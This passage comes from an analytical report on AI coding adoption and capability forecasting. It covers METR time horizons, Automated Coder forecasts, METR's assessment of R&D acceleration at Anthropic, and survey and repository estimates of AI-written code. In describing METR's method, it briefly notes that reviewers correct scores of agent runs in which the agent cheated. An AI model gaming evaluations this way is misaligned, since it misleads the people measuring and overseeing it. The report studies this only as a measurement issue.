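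On average, the executives said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. But their estimates of its effects on revenue and employment implied a gain of only 0.6%. In the March version of the study, at least three-quarters of firms had no implied gain. Baslandze and colleagues think much of the difference comes from a delay, partly because employees are still experimenting and learning. That would not have to take much time to explain the gap, since 1.2% of a working year is about three days per employee.

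The executives expected the implied gain to reach 1.8% in 2026, the same as the gain they had reported for 2025. This fits a delay of about a year. It could also reflect excessive optimism about AI, since the 2026 figure was only a forecast.

The survey also found that capital deepening, an increase in capital per worker, accounted for only about 15% of the implied productivity gains, compared with roughly half in the computer boom of the 1990s. Most firms rent AI through subscriptions, so they buy hardly any new equipment. But the 15% figure is a poor measure of complementary investment. If an engineer spends a month writing tests, the company usually records the salary as an ordinary expense, which the survey's measure of capital leaves out.

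In the March version, 42% of firms that had not invested in AI called the technology immature, 36% said their workforce was untrained, and 36% had concerns about privacy. Better models might overcome the first objection without addressing the other two.

### What a software team has to change

For coding agents, the counterparts of the factory floor and the telephone directory are mostly rules, documents and habits. Some of them better models can help to build, and others they can't:

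- Security and legal approval settles who may see the company's code and who pays if the agent causes damage. Better models probably shorten this very little, and a more powerful agent may need a longer review. Amodei's account of large companies' purchasing suggests that this stage alone can delay a rollout considerably.
- An agent needs permissions, such as accounts, passwords and access to a safe copy of the customer database. A model can draft the settings in minutes, but a person still has to decide what it may touch. A good record makes that decision easier, and a record takes time to build.
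- Test suites are collections of automated checks that show whether a change has broken anything. Better models shorten this work a lot, because they can write the tests. In an old program, though, nobody may know what the correct result is, and a test based on the existing code can preserve its bugs.
- Review capacity is the number of changes that people can check properly. Better models may lengthen the queue at first by producing more changes, and studies of developers have found a bottleneck here. The queue shortens if the changes contain fewer mistakes and the team trusts them enough to check less.
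- Documentation of old code is probably where better models help most, since they can read a million lines and explain them. They can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down, such as why a bank rounds interest differently on accounts opened before 1998.
- Budgets for model use are awkward because the bill depends on how much work the agents do, while many companies budget for a fixed fee per engineer. Cheaper models reduce the cost of each task, but engineers may respond by giving them many more tasks. The finance department may still set the budget once a year.
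- New roles include writing specifications for agents and taking responsibility for what they produce. Better models need less detailed instructions, which makes training easier. They also change which work is left for people, so the company may have to redraw the same jobs a year later.

Better models therefore shorten reading and writing work, but have much less effect on decisions about risk, money and people's jobs. How much time this saves depends on whether tasks are done one after another or at the same time. Suppose a bank needs nine months for legal approval and then six months for tests and documentation. A better model that cuts the six months to one reduces the total from fifteen months to ten. But if the bank's engineers do the tests and documentation during the legal review, the total is nine months whether or not they use the better model.

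### When a J-curve becomes an excuse

People who believe in AI can use the J-curve to explain away any missing productivity gain. They can treat a rise in productivity as evidence that AI is working, and a fall as evidence that firms are still investing and will see the gain later. Rapid progress makes this worse, because each new model gives firms a reason to reorganise again and believers a reason to push back the date by which they expect the gain.

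The argument over computers had the same problem, because in 1990 a useless technology could have produced the same disappointing figures as a useful one that took a long time to pay off. David listed three explanations that economists gave for the missing productivity gains: the statistics failed to measure them, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the transition was going to be long and expensive. He preferred the last, and American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s.

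The explanations do make different predictions about individual firms. A firm in the dip should be spending noticeable time on preparation. If its engineers have written no tests, changed no procedures and learned no new skills, there is no hidden investment to explain the missing gain. Firms that complete the preparation should also become more productive than similar firms that bought the same tool and changed nothing. In the example above, the first group should be 30% more productive than before and the second 10%. If both groups are still at 10% two years after the first finished preparing, the preparation was probably a waste of money.

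Anyone who invokes a J-curve should say in advance what the firm is building, what it costs and when output should exceed its old level, so that the claim can be tested. The executives in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues came close to doing this with forecasts that implied a gain of 1.8% for 2026. If their answers about revenue and employment for that year again imply a gain of only 0.6%, while they still report much larger gains in output per worker, the case for a one-year delay will be much weaker.

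## What capability forecasts for coding measure

To tell whether firms are slow to adopt AI or the AI can't yet do the work, a forecaster needs to know what AI models could do at each date. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI agents software tasks that take humans different amounts of time, then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. That length is the agent's 50% time horizon.

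### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in one hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task.

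Each agent then tries every task six times, and reviewers correct the scores of runs in which it cheated. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, like the one Griliches used for corn, except that it falls as tasks get longer:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t. It equals one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter b sets how steeply P(t) falls as tasks get longer.

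A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people ten hours, and agents usually work several times faster than people. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

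The formula also gives horizons for other levels of reliability. If h is ten hours and b is 1, the agent completes 80% of tasks that take a person two and a half hours, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about six minutes. If the horizon doubles every four months and b stays the same, the agent's successors will complete ten-hour tasks 80% of the time after eight months and 99% of the time after two years and two months.

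METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. Even the 80% horizon depends partly on the formula METR fits to the results. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so improvement on the hardest tasks can flatten the whole curve and lower the model's 80% horizon (METR, 2026).

### From fifty minutes to a working week

When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure with their METR colleagues, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and that horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes. Its successor, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval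 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

That interval is so wide because METR had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. The January set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

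In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

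The growth rate is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of growth, which is a tolerable error in a forecast that covers several years.

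Progress may be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the trend to tasks that take months has to assume how hard those tasks are, which nobody has measured.

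### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's main tasks come with complete instructions, the necessary files and an automatic test of success. At the invented bank, somebody would first have to write the specification, grant the permissions and build the tests. The time horizon therefore measures what an agent can do for an organisation that has already made its complementary investments, which is a generous assumption about adoption.

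METR's human testers also knew nothing about the projects beforehand. An engineer who has worked on a program for years might need only 20 minutes for what METR counts as a two-hour task. METR recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer.

Agents do worse on work that is hard to check automatically. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

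OpenAI's data on its own work, published the same week, gave much lower figures than METR's chart. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is roughly an even chance of success at around three hours, far short of a working week. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

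The gap looks even larger at 80% reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates METR's measurements to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. He puts this at 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes.

Naam's comparison probably overstates the gap. METR never measured the 26.7 hours, which he reconstructed from a broader index of AI ability. Some of OpenAI's real tasks may also have been impossible, an objection he discusses. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect agent could barely reach 80% reliability. METR's tasks, by contrast, have gone through quality checks that remove broken ones. But Naam is right that a forecaster shouldn't read a week on METR's chart as a week of ordinary work at a company.

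### The Automated Coder milestone

Some forecasters avoid deciding which tasks to count by asking what a company would choose. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

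Suppose a company's engineers produce 100 units of software a year without AI and 300 with it. If the AI alone would produce only 40, the company would give up the AI rather than the engineers, even though the AI has tripled their output. The company reaches the milestone once the AI alone can produce more than 100.

This wording removes most of the adoption lag. The company doesn't have to lay anybody off, so employment law and loyalty to staff don't delay the date. The company also builds the AI and already uses it heavily, so the date doesn't depend on how fast banks approve contracts. The milestone still depends a little on adoption, because a company that has rebuilt its work around agents loses more by giving them up. Its engineers may be out of practice at writing code by hand, and perhaps nobody fully understands the newer parts of the program. In that case, the company could reach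 the milestone somewhat earlier without any improvement in the AI.

The group's December 2025 model used METR's time horizons to forecast this milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving by late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland gave it the same chance by early 2032. In the Q1 2026 update, they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

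Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that brings his forecast forward by just over six months. His forecast therefore moved partly because of measured progress and partly because of a judgement about what the measurements mean. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, later called this a huge weakness of the method, since it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

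### Measured speed-up

Their August update added two other kinds of evidence. The one they trust most is coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The time until an Automated Coder is then:

months = D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

U is the uplift today, A is the uplift at the milestone and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median guesses were 2 for U, 20 for A and 5 for D. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well:

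| Starting point | Uplift today | Doubling time | Months to an uplift of 20 | Date, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median guesses | 2 | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, adjusted growth | 4 | 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 1.04 | 5 months | 44 | April 2030 |

The lower bound comes from a METR study of developers that probably understated the benefit, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The survey figure is probably too high. Anthropic's employees reported a typical uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later, but the first figure came from 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second was a different kind of average. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because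 the sample was small and people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

Uplift also depends on adoption inside the company. If half the engineers use an agent that makes them four times as fast and the other half don't use it, the average uplift is 2.5. If the other half then start using the same agent, the average rises to 4. Uplift minus 1 doubles, from 1.5 to 3, with no improvement in the model. This effect is probably modest at AI companies, where most engineers already use the tools, but it could account for most of the growth in uplift at a bank.

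### Why revenue is a mixed signal

The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. It starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points of ECI. The AI Futures Project extends this relationship to the revenue its forecasters would expect of a company that has just built an Automated Coder.

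Revenue is some evidence of ability, because people pay for what they find useful. It also has an advantage over benchmarks, since customers bring their own messy work and stop paying if the model can't do it. But revenue depends on how many customers there are, how much they use and what they pay, and these can change for reasons other than a better model. If all models stopped improving tomorrow, the invented bank would still finish its security review and start paying, as would many other companies, and revenue might double while ECI stayed the same.

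In the historical data, models improved while more companies signed up, but the method attributes all of the revenue growth to better models. Its forecast could therefore be too early or too late. Revenue may reach the chosen level before an Automated Coder exists if it is growing fast because customers are approving last year's models. If customers are slow to approve new models, an AI company could have an Automated Coder internally while its revenue still reflects older ones.

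Growth in total revenue can also speed up without any company growing faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose. Todd adds that competition from open models probably keeps prices below what the AI is worth to customers.

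The AI Futures Project allows for some of these problems by assuming growth of five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold, and it gives uplift more weight. Its three methods produced similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the uncertain inputs to all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

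In its August update, the group also clarified what its forecasts assume. Its earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for non-technical delays such as government intervention, but some of its forecasters had assumed no such delays. The group now forecasts what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible, which brings its dates closer to pure capability forecasts.

### What surveys ask researchers

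Expert surveys have had a similar problem, even with careful wording. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told the 2,778 AI researchers in their 2023 survey to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 when the question was about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but only by 2116 when it was about machines that could fully automate every occupation.

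An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but respondents put it 69 years later. Perhaps "occupation" made them think of judges and nurses, and of whether anybody would accept a machine in those jobs, which is a question about adoption. They may also not have thought much about how the two questions are related. Both dates are now three years old and of little use as forecasts. But a survey that asked when AI could replace software engineers might get a much later answer than one that asked when it could do all of their tasks, and the difference wouldn't measure how long firms take to adopt AI.

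### AI companies as their own customers

An AI company that automates its own research is both developer and adopter. It needs no contract with an outside vendor, its staff know the model's weaknesses, and they can use the model before anyone else. Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch on April 7, so the capability date was earlier for its own engineers than for everyone else.

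AI companies also spend far more on AI per person than other firms do. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen. The median large firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, enough to cover about 13 days of one researcher's use at that rate.

Even at OpenAI, there is some adoption lag. In September 2026, the company's *Research acceleration* described researchers who ran several agents at once and whose use was growing faster than that of other teams there. This growth suggests that use hadn't yet reached its ceiling. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

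Amdahl's law applies to research as well. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, notes that if other essential work used to take half of everyone's time, even instant coding could at most double the amount of useful code. A much larger increase would mean that AI had sped up the other work too, or that people were writing code they wouldn't have bothered to write before.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

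The most direct evidence of how all this affects AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

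The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's own version of ECI. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR said this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

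Unreleased models make a large difference to the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a commentary on the assessment, Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but that the internal models rule this out. An outsider who dates abilities by public releases would therefore have noticed the acceleration late.

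METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80%. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Most of the data concern tasks with clear answers, the kind on which AI did best in METR's own tests.

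The assessment describes how fast one company's models are improving, so it doesn't directly measure how long a bank takes to adopt them. But it does mean that forecasts of capability and adoption aren't independent, because quick adoption inside a few AI companies makes new capabilities arrive sooner for everyone. A forecaster should count that adoption as part of the capability forecast.

### The November 2026 forecasts

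The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR published. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its rate without AI, roughly what one gets by taking 80% of METR's increase. The same calculation would give only about 1.3 if it started from METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching 1.7 by November.

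This update forecasts a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance before 2029.

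The new date is for a different milestone, so we can't add it directly to the Automated Coder series. Research requires both coding and judgement about which experiments are worth running, so an AI company would presumably have an Automated Coder by the time it reached the new milestone. If so, the forecast implies an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, earlier than the Q1 update's medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030.

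The methods behind the November forecast differ more than its headline suggests. Lifland and colleagues' main model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Extending the growth in self-reported uplift gives mid-2028, although that calculation leaves out any further acceleration from AI. The group published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

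## How much code AI writes: repository data, surveys and company figures

In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) that AI was generating 75% of the company's new code. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports a far lower figure for May. Across a million critical open-source repositories (the online folders that hold a project's code), 10% of pull requests had an agent as co-author. Both figures can be right, because AI's share of code depends on what counts as AI's work and what total it is divided by.

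Suppose 100 pull requests at the invented bank in June contain 10,000 new lines of code. Agents open 30 of the pull requests and, because theirs are larger, write 6,000 of the lines. Eight of the ten engineers use an agent every week. A journalist could truthfully give the bank's AI share as 30%, 60% or 80%.

All of these numbers measure use, so they give only a lower bound on what AI can do. If the bank accepted 6,000 lines from agents in June, agents could write those lines by June. The other 4,000 lines may have been too hard for agents, or may have come from the two engineers who never tried using them.

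### Finding AI's work in public code

Autocomplete leaves no record of which lines a developer accepted, so researchers have to infer AI's share from the code itself. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell AI-written functions (blocks of code that each do one job) from human-written ones. They looked only at functions in the programming language Python.

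Their human-written examples came mostly from 2018, before language models could write useful code. They had one model describe each function in English and another write a new function from the description. The two versions did nearly the same job, so the classifier had to learn differences in style. Given one AI-written and one human-written function from outside its training data, it would score the AI-written one higher about 96% of the time.

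The researchers ran the classifier on 31 million functions from 80 million commits to open-source projects. They estimated that AI wrote 30% of American contributors' Python functions by December 2024, compared with 24% in Germany, 22% in India and 12% in China. The American estimate is about zero for 2020 and jumps after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which suggests that the classifier was detecting AI-written code. The classifier probably does worse on code that a developer has reworked, because its examples of AI code came straight from a model.

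The Chinese figure is less reliable because many programmers in China use a rival platform called Gitee. All of these estimates end just before interactive agents began to spread, so they describe a time when AI mostly completed lines of code and answered questions.

Agents are easier to trace than autocomplete. Many add themselves to a commit as co-author, and developers often keep a file of instructions for the agent alongside the code. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for such traces and estimated that 22 to 29% had adopted agents by February 21, 2026. Large, mature projects had adopted them about as often as small ones.

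That figure is a share of projects and doesn't measure how much of their code agents wrote. A project with an instruction file counts as an adopter even if the agent has written very little. But a developer can turn off the traces in the agent's settings, and the project would then look entirely human-written.

### GitHub's count of pull requests

The largest count comes from GitHub's annual report on its platform, *Octoverse* (2026). It found that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 started with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. There were 110 million of them, about six times as many as in March. The count generally includes private projects, which outside researchers can't see, as well as public ones, according to EconoTimes in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026).

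These figures imply that pull requests with no detected agent also grew by at least half between March and September. Agents started about 18 million pull requests in March, a sixth of September's 110 million. If that was 17% of March's total, the total was about 108 million, and some 90 million had no detected agent. If the agents' share in September was between 40 and 45%, roughly 135 to 165 million had none. Had that number stayed at 90 million, the agents' share in September would have been 55%.

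Agents may also account for some of that growth. GitHub can count only the agents it detects, and it calls the result a floor, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). If a developer has an agent write code on a laptop and then opens the pull request by hand, GitHub may well count it as the developer's work alone.

The 40% figure could also understate agents' share of code, because their pull requests seem to be larger. About 87% of them changed more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests. But GitHub counted first drafts, which people may have completely rewritten or thrown away. The figures also don't measure the software's quality. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that gains in coding did not produce equally large gains in software output.

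GitHub has an interest in a high number because it now earns more when agents do more work. On the day it released the report, it also introduced a new way to buy Copilot, in which large customers pay for what they use instead of a subscription (Constantin 2026, *GitHub Universe*).

The growth in agents' pull requests could come from either capability or adoption. According to EconoTimes, GitHub said the growth picked up around June and attributed it to better models, more tools and workflows for agents, and wider use of agents in the cloud, but didn't say how much each contributed. Better models would be a gain in capability, while new workflows would mostly be adoption, as teams found ways to use models they already had.

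Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), which tracks public GitHub projects, found signs of an agent on 32.5% of the pull requests it sampled up to late September. That is lower than GitHub's figure but reasonably close, given that Amplifying can't see private projects.

AI World's figure is further from GitHub's. It rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026, while GitHub's was already 17% in March 2026. People who maintain software that thousands of companies depend on may be more careful about what they accept from agents. GitHub's total also includes personal websites and weekend experiments, where an agent's mistakes matter little.

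### What developers report

Surveys can reach developers whose code is private. For *AI Coding Agents* (2026), JetBrains, a company that makes code editors, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. It found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. JetBrains also sells AI tools, so it benefits if developers believe that everyone else uses agents. But it adjusted the results so that its own customers wouldn't dominate them, and it reported that only 9% of developers used its AI products, compared with 39% for Claude Code.

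JetBrains also asked developers what percentage of the code they had produced for work in the previous month was "fully generated by AI agents". The average answer was 47%, according to *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). The averages were 38% for code written with some AI assistance and 27% for code written with none.

Those averages add up to 112%. Developers picked from ranges such as 1–20%, and JetBrains used the midpoint of each range. Someone who chose 81–99% for agents and 1–20% for each of the other two categories would count as 90% plus 10.5% plus 10.5%, or 111%. If we scale the averages down to total 100%, the agents' share is 42%.

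The 47% is also an average over developers, which is not the same as a share of all code. JetBrains sorted its respondents into groups:

| Group | Share of developers | Average share of their code that agents generate |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic coders | 31% | 84% |
| AI-assisted coders | 47% | 40% |
| Manual coders | 23% | 10% |

If everyone produces the same amount of code, agents write about 47% of it. That share rises to about 61% if each agentic coder produces three times as much as anybody else, which is plausible for someone running several agents at once. The developers' survey answers are the same in both cases.

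AI use also varies a lot by region and programming language. In China, Japan and South Korea, about a third of developers said agents generated more than 80% of their code, compared with 16% in Europe and the UK. Developers who mainly write C or C++, which are common in operating systems and devices, wrote 38% of their code without any AI.

Some of this is the opposite of what Daniotti and colleagues found for 2024. China had the least AI-written code of their six countries, and in the United States newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, compared with 28% for the most experienced users. In JetBrains' survey, senior developers were more likely than juniors to leave nearly all of their code to agents. Perhaps autocomplete and chatbots helped beginners most, while agents suit people who know what to ask for and can spot a bad answer. The results could also differ because Daniotti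 and colleagues studied open-source Python, while JetBrains asked about paid work in any language.

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) puts the share of committed code that was "generated or significantly assisted by AI tools" at 42%, based on developers' answers in October 2025. This measure is broader than the one behind JetBrains' 47% because it includes code that a person wrote with a lot of help from autocomplete. The closest match in JetBrains' survey is the share of code not written entirely by hand, which is about three-quarters.

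Sonar's respondents expected AI's share of their code to reach 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027. JetBrains' results are much higher, but they don't show whether the forecast was right, because JetBrains asked about "some AI assistance", a looser standard than Sonar's "significantly assisted".

Sonar surveyed only people who had used AI at work in the past year, which pushes its average up. Of the 1,149 respondents, 979 answered this question. The same chart puts AI's share of code at 6% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. If those figures also come from people surveyed in October 2025, they depend on respondents' memories. Sonar sells software that checks code for mistakes, so it benefits if companies think they have a lot of AI-written code to check.

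Small changes in wording can also make survey results from different years hard to compare. From 2023 to 2025, the programming site Stack Overflow asked developers whether they used AI tools in their "development process". In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work" and had them tick the kinds they used. It also stopped asking whether they were developers by profession, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*. A change in the results between 2025 and 2026 could therefore come from the new questionnaire, as with the Census Bureau's survey of firms.

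### What companies say about themselves

Google put the share of its new code written by AI at 25% in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google's engineers review the code before the company uses it.

On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, getting from 25% to 50% takes as long as getting from 50% to 75%. At Google, AI's share of code took about a year to rise from 25% to 50% and about six months to rise from 50% to 75%, so the growth rate, k, roughly doubled from 1.1 to 2.2 per year. Iowa's farmers switched to hybrid corn at a k of 1.02, which is close to Google's earlier rate and less than half its later one.

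Three data points show a trend only roughly, and the meaning of "AI-generated" probably changed over the period. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) describes a change from engineers prompting an AI to engineers supervising teams of agents. In 2024 most of Google's AI-generated code was presumably autocomplete that an engineer had accepted, while by 2026 agents wrote much of it. The faster growth may therefore reflect better AI rather than faster adoption by engineers.

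The kind of work can also affect the percentage. Google said agents and engineers had completed a complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. A migration moves a program from one system or language to another and can require similar changes to a huge number of lines. If Google counts those lines as new code, a few big migrations could raise the percentage while engineers still did most of the difficult work by hand. Google also sells the Gemini models its engineers use, and Pichai gave the 75% figure in a post about an event for its cloud customers.

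Some engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI say that AI writes about 100% of their code. They are describing their own work, and Redwood Research has questioned how high Anthropic's share was across the company. These engineers also help make the tools, and an engineer who still writes half of his code by hand has less reason to publicize it. In JetBrains' survey, only 22% of developers said that agents generated more than 80% of their code. Even among those who mainly used OpenAI's Codex, the share was 42%.

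Banks, insurers and manufacturers are a much better test of how far AI coding has spread, but good figures for them are scarce. The nearest substitute is a survey of 200 American technology managers by Hanover Research for New Relic, which sells software-monitoring tools. Two-thirds of the managers said that AI generated or significantly refactored (restructured without changing what it does) 51% to 75% of their organisation's weekly code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

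Those answers probably overstate the share at a typical large firm. The managers worked at larger companies that already used AI for software engineering, so the invented bank would not have qualified until it started using AI. Some of the managers may have worked for technology companies. They were also estimating other people's work, and the category included old code that AI had tidied up.

### Anthropic's observed exposure

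A share of code covers only one part of a software engineer's job. Anthropic has tried to cover all of it with a measure called observed exposure, which it compares with what language models could do in theory. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Take the list of tasks for an occupation from O*NET, a database of what workers do in about 800 American occupations.
2. Keep the tasks that a language model could in theory make at least twice as fast, using ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023.
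3. Count a task as covered if enough people use Anthropic's Claude models for it at work.
4. Give the task full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if Claude helps a person do it.
5. Average over all the occupation's tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

Suppose a job is 50% writing code, 30% testing and 20% customer meetings. Claude writes the code automatically and helps people with the testing, but nobody uses it for the meetings. Observed exposure is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 65%.

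The theoretical figure uses only the 2023 ratings. A task scores 1 if a worker could do it twice as fast with a language model alone, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. If coding and testing score 1 and meetings score 0.5, the job's theoretical exposure is 90%.

Testing accounts for 15 of the 25 percentage points in this example's gap. It gets half weight because a person is involved, even if every tester already uses Claude all day, so part of the gap would remain after everyone had adopted AI.

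Anthropic found a theoretical figure of 94% and an observed figure of 33% for computer and mathematical occupations as a whole. The observed figure for computer programmers was 75%, the highest of any occupation. In US statistics, programmers mostly write code to somebody else's specification and are a separate occupation from software developers, and a much smaller one, so the 75% doesn't apply to most of the people this report calls engineers.

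The 94% figure reflects whether AI could speed up a task, which is a much weaker condition than doing the task alone, and it includes tasks for which the necessary software may not exist. Comparing it with the 33% therefore doesn't show how much of what AI can do firms have adopted. The 94% also can't show progress, because the ratings have stayed the same since 2023 while models have gone from completing lines of code to completing week-long tasks.

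The 33% figure could be too low or too high. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, so a task engineers do entirely with Copilot or Codex counts as uncovered. But once enough people use Claude for a task, the whole task counts as covered, even if most workers still do it by hand. A figure of 75% for programmers therefore doesn't mean AI does three-quarters of their work.

Anthropic attributes some of the gap to limits of the models, legal constraints, the need for particular software, and steps that a person has to check. The measure can't separate these causes. It does show which tasks people have already brought to Claude, and it may be more useful for following one occupation over several years. Even then, coverage could rise because customers switched to Claude from rival products. JetBrains reports that the share of developers using Claude Code at work rose from 18% to 39% between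 January and the middle of 2026, and some of the new users had presumably been using another company's AI for the same tasks.

### The figures side by side

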